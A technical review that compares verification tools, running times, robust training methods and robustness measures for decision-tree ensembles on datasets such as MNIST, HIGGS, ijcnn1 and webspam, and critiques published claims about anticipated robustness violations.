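The robustly trained MNIST model has a verified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2. The full ten-step search for a lower bound took 12.6 seconds per image on this model, so a single check at ε = 0.2 should take less time. The mixed-integer method took about ten minutes per image.

Chen and colleagues' tool had a median speed-up over the nine datasets of 71 times for ordinary models and 49 times for robustly trained ones. Only a few models showed the speed-up of hundreds of times that they describe. The largest speed-ups also came with a weaker bound, which on HIGGS was about a fifth below r*.

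Later tools have improved on these results. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas gave tighter bounds than earlier tools, found exact answers more often, and ran orders of magnitude faster.

### Silva and VoTE

Exact tools at first scaled poorly to images. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used the first version of VoTE to try to list every region where an MNIST model's output is constant, with trees of depth 10. This worked for up to four trees, but they stopped a run with five trees after 72 hours. To check robustness on the same images, they let only a block of 5 × 5 pixels change at a time and moved the block across the image.

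Ranzato and Zanella then compared Silva with VoTE in 2020, letting all 784 pixels change by at most one brightness level out of 255. They ran both tools on an AMD Ryzen 7 1700X processor and allowed seven hours for the 10,000 test images. The times below are for the whole test set.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 20 s | 11 s |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 4,353 s | 7,704 s |
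| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 8,289 s | over 7 hours |
| Boosted trees | 75 | 10 | 6 s | 116 s |
| Boosted trees | 100 | 10 | 147 s | 974 s |
| Boosted trees | 150 | 10 | 9,459 s | over 7 hours |

Silva was faster than VoTE on most models, but the comparison was uneven for the two models that VoTE did not finish. Silva could stop processing an image after 60 seconds, and it left roughly 80 images undecided on each of these models. VoTE had only an overall time limit, so a few difficult images could have used up most of its time.

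*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* repeated the comparison on identical models, using computers with 32-core Intel Xeon Gold 6130 processors, and measured memory as well as time. The order of the trees in the model file can affect VoTE's speed, because the tool processes them in that order.

Verification time varies widely between test points, which average times don't show. Ranzato and Zanella also tested Silva on Sensorless, a dataset of electric motor measurements with 48 features and 11 classes, at ε = 0.01. For a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 7, Silva took 8,203 seconds to check 10,000 test points. The slowest tenth of the points took about 99% of that time, and one alone took 1,355 seconds. Silva decided 99.79% of the points in under 30 seconds each, so a time limit per point saves a lot of time on such a model and leaves very few points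 undecided.

### Running times in 2025

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, published in July 2025, gives more recent times for the mixed-integer method. The researchers used SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single core of an AMD EPYC 7543 processor. They trained models in eight ways on six datasets of at most 10,000 records each, and kept a fifth of the records for testing. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On each dataset, the slowest type of model took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

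These times are much shorter than the 68 minutes per point on HIGGS in 2019, but the difference does not show how much solvers have improved. The 2025 experiments only checked whether a counterexample existed at one small ε, which can be much easier than finding the nearest one. The datasets were also far smaller than HIGGS, which has 10.5 million training records.

In the study, boosted models were easier to verify than random forests, typically by a factor of about ten. However, each type of model was tuned separately, so the numbers and depths of the trees differed. The researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from size and how much from the way the trees were built.

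Earlier experiments that compared forests and boosted models with equal numbers and depths of trees mostly found the boosted models faster to verify. On MNIST with 25 trees of depth 10, VoTE took 1,217 seconds to verify a forest and 82 seconds to verify a boosted model. Silva took 4,353 seconds for a forest of 50 trees of depth 10, and 1 second for a boosted model of the same size.

The result was the opposite on Sensorless. With 25 trees of depth 5, Silva took 6 seconds for the forest and 142 seconds for the boosted model. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that the training library, CatBoost, may be responsible. It uses the same test at every node on a level, and they found that more leaves are reachable in such trees. But their boosted MNIST models were also trained with CatBoost and were easy to verify.

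The choice of ε may explain the difference. For MNIST, ε was one brightness level, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half the ε used for Sensorless. The boosted MNIST models were robust on over 90% of the test images, compared with 14% to 30% of the records for the boosted Sensorless models. This suggests that the MNIST neighbourhoods crossed few important thresholds, so Silva would have had few combinations of leaves to check.

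### Depth and number of trees in collision detection

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained models to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The six inputs describe the distance between the vehicles, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. A simulator produced 30,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. VoTE checked every test example for robustness at ε = 0.05 on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-2500K processor.

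The table also shows a second set of models, for which the researchers added 25 copies of each training example with random noise of up to 0.05 in every input. "Robust" here means both correct and stable.

| Model | Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Robust | Time | Robust, noisy training | Time, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 20 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 s | 59.4% | 209 s |
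| Forest | 10 | 25 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s | 60.0% | 904 s |
| Forest | 20 | 20 | 94.2% | 29.5% | 367 s | 31.3% | 7,640 s |
| Forest | 20 | 25 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s | 32.7% | 53,387 s |
| Boosted | 5 | 20 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 s | 50.7% | 2 s |
| Boosted | 5 | 25 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 2 s | 46.2% | 4 s |
| Boosted | 15 | 20 | 95.8% | 34.0% | 222 s | 33.3% | 391 s |
| Boosted | 15 | 25 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 s | 32.5% | 1,642 s |

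Deeper trees made the models more accurate but less robust. Adding five trees made the forests slightly more robust and the boosted models less robust, although the effect was tiny for the deepest trees. VoTE finished every check, so each point counted as not robust either has a real counterexample or was misclassified. In the most accurate forest, about 65% of the test points were classified correctly but had a counterexample.

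Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspected that the models had fitted their noiseless training data too closely. Training with noise made the shallow models more robust, by up to 10.5 percentage points, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. However, the deepest boosted models became slightly less robust.

Training on noisy data also made verification slower. For the largest forest, the time rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. Many branches in the original forests had stopped before the maximum depth, and the researchers found that the noise made them grow longer. This gave VoTE more combinations of leaves to check.

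### Digits give a different picture

On MNIST, the same researchers found that larger models were more robust. When only a 5 × 5 block of pixels could change, the robustness of a forest of 25 trees rose from 74.8% at depth 10 to 84.0% at depth 15, and was about the same at depth 20. For boosted trees of depth 10, robustness rose from 65.8% with 25 trees to 78.8% with 100.

Ranzato and Zanella's results suggest that stability increases with tree depth only up to a point. In forests of 25 trees trained with the entropy criterion, stability rose from 19.7% at depth 5 to 39.4% at depth 25, then fell to 36.4% at depth 50. Forests of 50 trees followed a similar pattern, but Silva left enough images undecided that the fall at depth 50 is uncertain.

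Two effects of depth could reconcile these results. Shallow trees are too simple for digits (the forest with 25 trees of depth 5 was only 85.6% accurate), so more depth helps such a forest separate the classes. Once the trees are deep enough, further splits may mainly add thresholds close to the data, where small changes to an input can cross them. The collision forests may have reached this point earlier, since they were already about 90% accurate at depth 10.

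*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found a similar effect of depth on other data. For ordinary forests, the researchers looked for the ε at which about a tenth of the correct predictions could be changed. Deeper trees lowered this ε on three of the four plotted datasets, and the fourth, Ionosphere, showed no clear pattern. Beyond a certain number, adding trees had little effect.

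The MNIST results for boosted trees are harder to reconcile. Both research groups trained a model with 50 trees of depth 10, with nearly equal accuracies of 95.7% and 95.6%. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found their model robust on 73.9% of the images when only 25 pixels could change at a time, but Ranzato and Zanella found theirs robust on 94.0% when every pixel could change, which is a much harder test. Tree count, depth and ε were the same in both experiments, so they cannot explain the difference.

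The most obvious difference is the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree contributes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani raised it to 0.5, while Ranzato and Zanella kept CatBoost's default. The number of trees had opposite effects in the two experiments. At the default rate, robustness fell slightly, from 94.0% with 50 trees to about 92.2% with 150. Neither group varied the learning rate alone, so its effect is unconfirmed.

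### Tree ensembles and other models

In the earliest of these experiments, Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven ordinary models to tell the digits 2 and 6 apart, including a boosted model with 1,000 trees, a forest with 80 trees, a neural network and a support vector machine. They looked for the smallest change that would alter each model's prediction on 100 test images that all the models classified correctly. The two tree ensembles needed the smallest changes to alter their predictions under all four norms, L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

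This comparison is somewhat biased against the trees, because the mixed-integer method found the exact minimum change for them, while the attacks on the neural network and the support vector machine were only approximate. Better attacks might have found smaller changes for those two models and narrowed the gap.

Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a boosted model to resist changes to a few pixels. In every round of boosting, they added a copy of each training image with up to 28 pixels altered to mislead the current model. The resulting model seemed the most robust of all under L0, but was less robust than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞.

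The distances for the new model are only upper bounds, so its losses in robustness are more certain than its gain under L0. Where an upper bound is below the ordinary model's exact distance, the new model must be less robust. The upper bound under L0 is higher, but a smaller change that alters the prediction might exist, so the new model may not be more robust there.

### Robust training

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a robust training method for boosted trees. At each split, the method accounts for the worst change an attacker could make within a set distance. For the datasets below, the ordinary and robust models had the same number of trees and maximum depth.

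| Dataset | ε in training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Average r*, ordinary | Average r*, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.049 | 0.112 |
| Forest cover | 0.2 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.0028 | 0.0084 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.011 | 0.264 |
| Webspam | 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.00076 | 0.015 |

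On MNIST, the average r* grew 24-fold with no loss of accuracy. On HIGGS it only tripled, and accuracy fell by five points.

The 2025 study tested robust training at much smaller distances. It chose ε separately for each dataset, aiming for a value at which an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. The first number in each cell below is accuracy, and the second is accuracy under the worst change within ε. Groot is a robust training method for forests, and Robust Boost is one for boosted models.

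| Dataset | ε | Ordinary forest | Ordinary boosted | Groot forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 77% / 10% | 76% / 3% | 77% / 76% | 78% / 78% |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58% / 41% | 56% / 45% | 59% / 58% | 60% / 60% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92% / 83% | 85% / 80% | 94% / 92% | 92% / 90% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97% / 86% | 93% / 84% | 97% / 86% | 94% / 83% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73% / 70% | 69% / 66% | 70% / 69% | 73% / 72% |
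| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 85% / 84% | 81% / 81% | 85% / 84% | 85% / 85% |

Robust training made a large difference on the fraud data and very little on the last three datasets. One reason for the small differences may be that the researchers tuned every model, including the ordinary ones, for both accuracy and robustness. They warn that a model can appear robust because it predicts the most common class almost everywhere, so high robustness does not by itself mean it has learned to detect fraud.

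The study also included the robust boosting method that Chen and colleagues had used. On the fraud data, accuracy under the worst change was 41% with this method and 3% with ordinary boosting. On the other datasets, the improvement was four percentage points or less. The study states that the method did not improve robustness, but these results are more mixed.

Robust Boost and Groot gave the best results overall, but their running times differ. On the fraud data, training took 2,823 seconds for Robust Boost and 2.5 seconds for Groot. Verifying a Groot forest took 10 to 100 times longer than training it, while verifying a Robust Boost model took about a tenth of its training time. Even so, Groot usually took less time in total.

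### What attacks on security models show

In 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev tested forests and XGBoost models on four cybersecurity datasets, using attacks instead of a verifier. The models had 100 or 200 trees, and each feature could change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows their index, which is the average accuracy under attack over ten values of ε, for two attacks. They ran Square Attack on 300 test records and HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted class, on 120.

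| Dataset | Forest, Square Attack | Forest, HopSkipJump | XGBoost, Square Attack | XGBoost, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Without an attack, accuracy was between 96% and 99.9%. On UNSW-NB15, Square Attack reduced the forest's accuracy to almost zero once ε exceeded 0.167, so nearly all of the sampled records have a counterexample within that distance.

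The scores are upper limits, so they do not prove which kind of model is more robust. On UNSW-NB15, the forest scored 0.844 under one attack and 0.184 under the other. A better attack on the phishing data might lower the forest's 0.793 by as much, putting it below XGBoost's 0.362.

Rajhans and Khawarev used five random seeds to repeat the comparison between Square Attack and the slope-estimating attack ZOO. The gap between the two attacks was consistent, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset for XGBoost.

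Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained the models on records altered by Square Attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost's score rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while the forest's fell from 0.769 to 0.720. Because they used Square Attack both to alter the training records and to measure the improvement, XGBoost may have gained less robustness to other changes. On UNSW-NB15, however, its scores also improved by 0.081 under HopSkipJump and 0.045 under ZOO, which suggests that at least some of the benefit extends beyond Square Attack.

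### How ε and scaling affect the results

Some results seem to conflict only because they were measured at different values of ε. Ranzato and Zanella's ordinary boosted models were robust on more than 90% of MNIST images, whereas Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary boosted model needed robust training to withstand larger changes. One brightness level is about 0.004 on Chen and colleagues' scale, so their ordinary model's average r* of 0.011 is almost three levels. At ε = 0.2, each pixel can change by up to 51 levels.

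The same ε can also be a different fraction of the range for different features. In the collision data, most inputs run from 0 to 1, but the turning speeds run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 is 5% of the range for most inputs and 2.5% for the turning speeds.

Scaling by standard deviations creates another problem for yes-or-no features. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a change of 0.3 standard deviations moves it by at most 0.15. No real record has a value of 0.85 for such a feature, but lowering the value from 1 to 0.85 may still change a model's prediction if the model has a threshold between the two. A change this small cannot cross a threshold at 0.5. Two models that agree on every real record can therefore differ in measured robustness because their training software placed the thresholds differently.

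Choosing ε separately for each dataset makes their difficulty more similar, but the result can still be unstable. The 2025 study's values range from 0.00015 for card fraud to 0.06 for German credit, a factor of about 400. The fraud value was supposed to reduce an ordinary forest's accuracy by about a tenth, but in the later training experiment, ordinary forests lost 87% of their accuracy at the same ε. The researchers had tuned the forests differently in the two experiments, and robustness may change sharply around such a small ε if many thresholds lie close to the data. Measuring robustness at several values of ε would reveal such a drop, which a single percentage can miss.

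## Violations compared with true labels and nearby training data

A verifier can prove that a prediction changes somewhere near a test point, but determining whether the change is a mistake requires labelled data. Ranzato and Zanella use the true label of the test point. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra and colleagues use the labels of nearby training points, which may show that the true class also changes within the neighbourhood.

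### Four categories of test point

Ranzato and Zanella sort test points by whether the model classifies them correctly and whether its prediction is stable. The table shows the result for a random forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 25. They tested it on 10,000 MNIST images and allowed every pixel to change by one brightness level.

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.3% (robust) | 56.8% (fragile) | 96.2% |
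| Wrong | 0.1% (vulnerable) | 3.7% (broken) | 3.8% |
| Total | 39.4% | 60.6% | 100% |

Every correctly classified point is either robust or fragile, so these two shares add up to the accuracy. The robust and vulnerable shares add up to the stability. Some sums in the table are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

The word "vulnerable" can mislead here, because the model already gets these points wrong and nobody has to attack them.

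In this forest, fewer than 0.4% of the stable predictions were wrong, compared with about 6% of the unstable ones. In a much smaller forest, with five trees of depth 5, about 11% of the stable predictions and 27% of the unstable ones were wrong. Stability is therefore some evidence that a prediction is correct, but instability is weak evidence of an error, since about 94% of the larger forest's unstable predictions were correct.

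Fragility can rise because a model has become more accurate. In Ranzato and Zanella's comparison of 25-tree forests on the Sensorless motor data, increasing the depth from 5 to 15 raised accuracy from 89.5% to 99.9% and fragility from 58.5% to 77.6%. About nine percentage points of the increase in fragility came from more unstable predictions. The other ten came from a fall in broken points from 10.2% to 0.1%, because an unstable point changes from broken to fragile when the model starts to classify it correctly. Dividing fragility by accuracy removes this effect and gives the share of correct predictions that were unstable, which rose from 65% to 78%.

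### Rotated and resized images

In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (2023), Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani applied the four categories to changes a camera might produce, such as a slight rotation combined with different lighting. They trained small forests and boosted models on handwritten digits and letters and checked them with VoTE.

The usual L∞ neighbourhood suits rotations poorly, because a rotation changes some pixels a great deal and others hardly at all. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore give each pixel its own interval:

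1. Rotate the image in small steps and record the pixel's value at each step.
2. Take the lowest and highest of these values.
3. Subtract a margin for darker lighting from the lowest value, and add a margin for brighter lighting to the highest.

In the paper's example, a pixel with an initial value of 5 takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image rotates. Its range is therefore 1 to 6, which a lighting margin of 1 in each direction widens to 0 to 7. Together, the intervals for all pixels form a box, which VoTE can search like any other.

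For the digits, they rotated the images by 1,001 angles between 0° and 10° and let each pixel become up to two brightness levels darker or three brighter. For the letters, they enlarged or shrank the images by up to 10% in 201 steps and allowed the same brightness changes. They had doubled the training data by adding randomly rotated or resized images, so the models had already been trained on similar changes. The table shows the models with trees of depth 5, each tested on 10,000 images.

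| Images | Model | Trees | Accuracy | Robust | Fragile | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated | Forest | 5 | 76.59% | 2.75% | 73.84% | 23.41% |
| Digits, rotated | Forest | 20 | 83.20% | 1.37% | 81.83% | 16.80% |
| Digits, rotated | Boosted | 5 | 79.56% | 40.89% | 38.67% | 20.44% |
| Digits, rotated | Boosted | 20 | 91.61% | 20.21% | 71.40% | 8.39% |
| Letters, resized | Forest | 5 | 45.83% | 3.46% | 42.37% | 54.17% |
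| Letters, resized | Forest | 20 | 54.41% | 3.51% | 50.90% | 45.59% |
| Letters, resized | Boosted | 5 | 50.75% | 2.23% | 48.52% | 49.25% |
| Letters, resized | Boosted | 20 | 71.56% | 0.10% | 71.46% | 28.44% |

The boosted digit model with 20 trees classified 9,161 images correctly, but only 2,021 of these predictions were stable. The boosted letter model of the same size had 10 stable predictions. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani suspect overfitting, because adding trees to the digit models made them more accurate and less robust.

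They conclude that the models perform "spectacularly poorly" on images with such changes. This goes further than the evidence, because the box contains many images that no rotation can produce, and a counterexample may be one of them. Suppose a pen stroke moves from one pixel to the next as the image turns, so that the first pixel falls from 200 to 50 while the second rises from 50 to 200. The box also allows both pixels to be 50, which erases the stroke, or both to be 200, which doubles its width.

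A proof of stability for the whole box also covers the rotated images inside it, apart from tiny gaps between the tested angles, so the 20-tree boosted model withstands these rotations on at least 20.21% of the images. The true share could be anywhere from there up to 91.61%, the model's accuracy. Running the model on the 1,001 rotated versions of each image would lower this upper limit, but the study does not report doing so.

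The table has no column for vulnerable points because Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani found none in any experiment. This is surprising because their boosted digit model with five trees misclassified about a fifth of all images, yet all 4,089 of its stable predictions were correct. By contrast, about one in nine stable predictions was wrong in Ranzato and Zanella's forest of five trees. The two studies use different neighbourhoods, so the zeros may be genuine. But the program would also produce them if it compared each prediction with the true label instead of the original prediction, since a misclassified image would then always fail. That would contradict the written definition, which uses the original prediction. Such an error would move points from vulnerable to broken but leave the robust and fragile shares unchanged.

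Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also warn that a wide range of rotations or sizes can include images that no longer resemble the original digit or letter. They recommend small ranges, chosen with an expert's help. If the range is too wide, the correct label changes within the neighbourhood, and a model that keeps the same prediction throughout is wrong on some of the images.

### When the prediction should change

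Tabular data raises the same problem. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university that accepts applicants above a certain grade. With a cut-off of 8.0, an applicant with 8.05 gets in and one with 7.96 does not. A model that has learned this rule perfectly has a robustness violation around both applicants at ε = 0.1.

If a rule depends on a continuous feature such as a grade, some pairs of almost identical inputs must get different outputs. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* points out that such rules therefore always have counterexamples to global robustness, which requires similar inputs to get the same output everywhere. Local robustness requires this only around particular test points, but a model with a correct boundary still violates it at every test point close enough to that boundary.

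To separate such cases from possible errors, Chandra and colleagues look at the training points in the neighbourhood of the test point. They call a violation

- **anticipated** if some of these training points have different labels,
- **unanticipated** if there are training points and all of them have the same label,
- **inconclusive** if there are no training points to compare.

The first class is justified because any model that correctly classifies both a positive and a negative training point in the neighbourhood of x must have a violation at x. The model gives the two points different predictions, so at least one of them differs from its prediction at x.

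Two points in the same neighbourhood are at most 2ε apart, so no violation can be anticipated if all training points with different labels are further apart than this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved the related result that if every two points from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct throughout the radius-r neighbourhood of every point.

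The proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. If a point in class A moves by at most r, it stays within r of class A. The classes are at least 2r apart, so the point is still at least 2r − r = r from every other class, and no other class is closer. Tree ensembles can also be robust in this way on a finite set of training points if the points are more than 2ε apart in L∞ distance. The L∞ neighbourhoods of radius ε are then boxes that do not overlap, and a deep enough tree can give each box the label of its training point. The result shows that such a model exists, but ordinary training may not find it.

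### The classes in the three-tree example

In the three-tree example, the negative point (0.50, 0.50) has a counterexample at (0.60, 0.76) when ε = 0.30 and both features can range from 0.20 to 0.80. The example has no training data, so here are three invented sets:

| Training points in the neighbourhood | Class of the violation |
|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.78) positive; (0.40, 0.40) and (0.55, 0.30) negative | Anticipated |
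| (0.30, 0.40), (0.45, 0.60) and (0.70, 0.30), all negative | Unanticipated |
| None; the nearest training point is (0.90, 0.50) | Inconclusive |

The model, the test point and the counterexample are the same in all three rows. With the first set, the model has learned a change present in the data, since it also assigns (0.30, 0.78) to the positive class. The second set contains no evidence that the true class changes, but none of its points has x2 above 0.75, where the model switches to positive, so the true class may change there too.

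### Results for ten models

Chandra and colleagues tested ten boosted models that Chen and colleagues had published, one with ordinary training and one with robust training for each of five datasets. They searched for violations with treeVerification, the tool that came with these models. For the robustly trained model on ijcnn1, a two-class dataset with 22 features, they report 258 violations at ε = 0.004 near 2,200 randomly chosen test points. Of these, 35 were anticipated (14%), 137 were unanticipated (53%) and 86 were inconclusive (33%).

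The table gives the counts for all ten models. The last column is the anticipated share of each model's violations.

| Model | ε | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Share anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer, robust | 0.278 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 95% |
| Breast-cancer, ordinary | 0.067 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 87% |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.036 | 389 | 2 | 1 | 99% |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.004 | 349 | 2 | 1 | 99% |
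| ijcnn1, robust | 0.004 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 14% |
| ijcnn1, ordinary | 0.004 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 34% |
| Webspam, robust | 0.004 | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0% |
| Webspam, ordinary | 0.004 | 10 | 96 | 19 | 8% |
| "Binary", robust | 0.004 | 784 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| "Binary", ordinary | 0.004 | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 99.5% |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that robustness checks would "grossly overstate the number of anomalies". They propose searching instead for glitches, which are small ranges of one feature in which the output moves one way and then back. Taken together, the ten models seem to support their conclusion, since 4,335 of the 5,440 violations (80%) were anticipated.

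This percentage depends heavily on which models are included. The ordinary "binary" model alone accounts for 43% of all violations. Giving each model equal weight lowers the anticipated share to 63%. On the four ijcnn1 and webspam models, unanticipated violations outnumber anticipated ones 783 to 178, and another 279 are inconclusive.

The class of a violation also depends on ε. A larger neighbourhood contains all the training points of a smaller one and possibly more. As ε grows, a violation can therefore go from inconclusive to unanticipated, and from either of these to anticipated, but never back. At ε = 0.278, each feature can move by 27.8% of its range in either direction, so a neighbourhood can cover 56% of the range of every feature. Such a large region can easily contain both healthy and cancerous samples, so finding both does not show that the samples resemble each other.

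Chandra and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values. The two breast-cancer models have different values of ε, as do the two diabetes models, so readers cannot tell from the table how robust training affected the number of violations on these datasets.

### What the classes leave out

The classification does not depend on where in the neighbourhood the prediction changes. Suppose the training points near (0.50, 0.50) are a positive one at (0.25, 0.25) and two negative ones. The model wrongly predicts negative at (0.25, 0.25) and predicts positive only when x2 is above 0.75, which is more than 0.50 away from the positive training point. The violation still counts as anticipated because the training labels differ, even though they support a change in one corner of the square and the prediction changes on the opposite side.

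The classification also ignores the test point's label and the model's prediction there. A violation is classified as unanticipated whether three nearby training points are all positive or all negative. But if the prediction changes from negative to positive, three negative points support the original prediction and cast doubt on the change, while three positive points support the change and suggest that the original prediction was wrong.

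It is unclear how to classify a violation with only one training point nearby. Chandra and colleagues define the classes in terms of pairs of training inputs, and a violation is inconclusive if the neighbourhood contains no pair. A violation with one nearby point is therefore inconclusive if a pair must consist of two different points, but unanticipated if a point can be paired with itself. Neither reading always makes sense. For example, a single positive training point at (0.60, 0.78) would be good evidence that the model's prediction should change near there, yet neither reading would class the violation as anticipated. The published counts do not include the number of violations with only one training point nearby.

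Finally, Chandra and colleagues assume that the training data contain no outliers. One wrong label is enough to make an unanticipated violation look anticipated. If 1% of labels are wrong at random and a neighbourhood contains 100 training points of the same true class, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is about 63%. Violations in densely populated regions would often look anticipated when they are not.

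Even well-known benchmarks contain such errors. Yang and colleagues found an image with more than one label in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and three pairs of duplicates in Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs. These few errors can affect only nearby violations, but they show why a single pair of conflicting labels is weak evidence of a real boundary.

Comparing each counterexample with the training points closest to it would be more informative. The change in prediction is probably justified if those points have the label that the model predicts for the counterexample, and probably an error if they have the other label. This comparison would require an actual counterexample for each violation, and it is unclear whether Chandra and colleagues had them.

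### Are the 258 violations counterexamples?

When treeVerification cannot prove a point robust, it does not normally produce a counterexample. Chandra and colleagues write that the tool "found" 258 violations on the robust ijcnn1 model. They do not say how many rounds of merging they used, or whether they ran the model on any of the points in question. Some of the 258 may therefore be robust points that the tool could not prove robust.

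This number may be small, because the tool's bounds were usually close to the exact distance on the same model. Chen and colleagues measured an average lower bound of 0.032 and an average r* of 0.036. But these averages may not hold for the points that matter here, whose bounds fall below 0.004.

Misclassified test points are another possible source of error, because Chen and colleagues' method assumes that the original prediction is correct. If a program gives the method the true label of a misclassified point, the model's prediction already differs from that label, so the point fails without any change to the input. The robust ijcnn1 model has an accuracy of 95.9%, so about 90 of 2,200 random test points would be misclassified. If they were included, they could account for up to a third of the 258 violations. Chandra and colleagues do not say whether they excluded misclassified points.

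The classification uses only the training points and ε, so it would not reveal either problem. It can assign a class to a robust point as well as to one with a counterexample. Applying it to the points that the tool proved robust would be a useful check. If the model fits its training data well, few of these points should have training points of both labels nearby. A large number would mean that the program finds nearby training points incorrectly.

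### More samples than test points

Chandra and colleagues say that they sampled 100 test points per feature for each model. This gives the 2,200 points they report for ijcnn1, but it gives more points than exist for three of the five datasets. The table compares the sample sizes with the dataset sizes in Chen and colleagues' paper. It uses the feature counts that Chandra and colleagues list, which differ between the two models for some datasets.

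| Dataset | Points to sample (robust / ordinary) | Test set | Training and test sets together | Violations (robust / ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 800 / 800 | 137 | 683 | 200 / 120 |
| Diabetes | 800 / 800 | 154 | 768 | 392 / 352 |
| ijcnn1 | 2,200 / 2,200 | 91,701 | 141,691 | 258 / 396 |
| Webspam | 7,600 / 9,900 | 50,000 | 350,000 | 461 / 125 |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 36,900 / 35,700 | 1,990 | 13,866 | 784 / 2,352 |

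The last row assumes that the "binary" models are Chen and colleagues' models for the digits 2 and 6. This is very likely, because both "binary" models have 1,000 trees and no other models in their paper have that many.

On four of the models, the violations outnumber the points in the test set. Chandra and colleagues may have drawn the same test points several times or used other data, but they do not say which.

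Repeated draws would make the percentages look more precise than they are, though they would not necessarily distort them. In a sample of 800 from 137 breast-cancer records, each record appears about six times on average, so the 10 unanticipated violations of the robust model could come from only one or two patients. Repetition also makes the pooled figure of 80% hard to interpret, because each dataset's weight depends on its number of features rather than its number of different cases.

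### Opposite labels within 0.004

The two "binary" models account for 3,125 of the 4,335 anticipated violations. For each of these, the neighbourhood must contain a training image of a 2 and one of a 6. Both must be within 0.004 of the test image, or about one brightness level in every pixel, so the two training images can be at most 0.008 apart.

Yang and colleagues measured such distances on MNIST, also with the L∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. The two closest training images with different labels were 0.737 apart, and the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label was 0.812. Given these distances, none of the violations can be anticipated. This holds even if Chandra and colleagues sampled images from outside the MNIST test set, because a neighbourhood could contain two training images with different labels only if ε were at least 0.368, about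 92 times the value in the table.

Chandra and colleagues report no inconclusive violations for either model, but one would expect almost all of these violations to be inconclusive. For a violation to be conclusive, a training image would have to match the test image to within one brightness level in all 784 pixels, which is very unlikely for two separate pieces of handwriting.

The paper may use a looser definition of "nearby" for training points. Its feature counts for these models are 369 and 357, not 784, which suggests that it counts only the pixels the trees use. If the distance measure also ignored the other pixels, training images could be closer together than Yang and colleagues found. But the models can tell the two digits apart with at least 99.7% accuracy using only those pixels, so a 2 and a 6 that match in all of them should be rare. A different scale for ε and a programming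 error are other possible explanations. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between them.

A similar question arises for the ordinary diabetes model. Each of its 349 anticipated violations requires two training records with opposite labels within 0.004 of a test record in all eight features, and there are only 614 training records. Suppose that each feature's values are spread evenly over just a tenth of its range, and that the features vary independently. A neighbourhood then covers 8% of the occupied range of each feature, so the expected number of training records inside it is 614 × 0.08^8, or about one millionth. This is only a rough estimate, because real features are correlated and a dataset can contain near-duplicates, but it is still hard to see how 99% of the violations could have two such records nearby. The estimate is even smaller for the 22 features of ijcnn1, where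 172 of the robust model's 258 violations supposedly had training data in the neighbourhood, which would require the dataset to contain many nearly identical records.

### Too few violations on webspam

The reported number of violations for the ordinary webspam model is too low. Chen and colleagues found an average r* of 0.00076 over 500 test points. At most 19% of these points can have an r* of 0.004 or more, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.19 × 0.004 = 0.00076 even if all the other distances were zero. At least 81% of the points must therefore have a counterexample at ε = 0.004.

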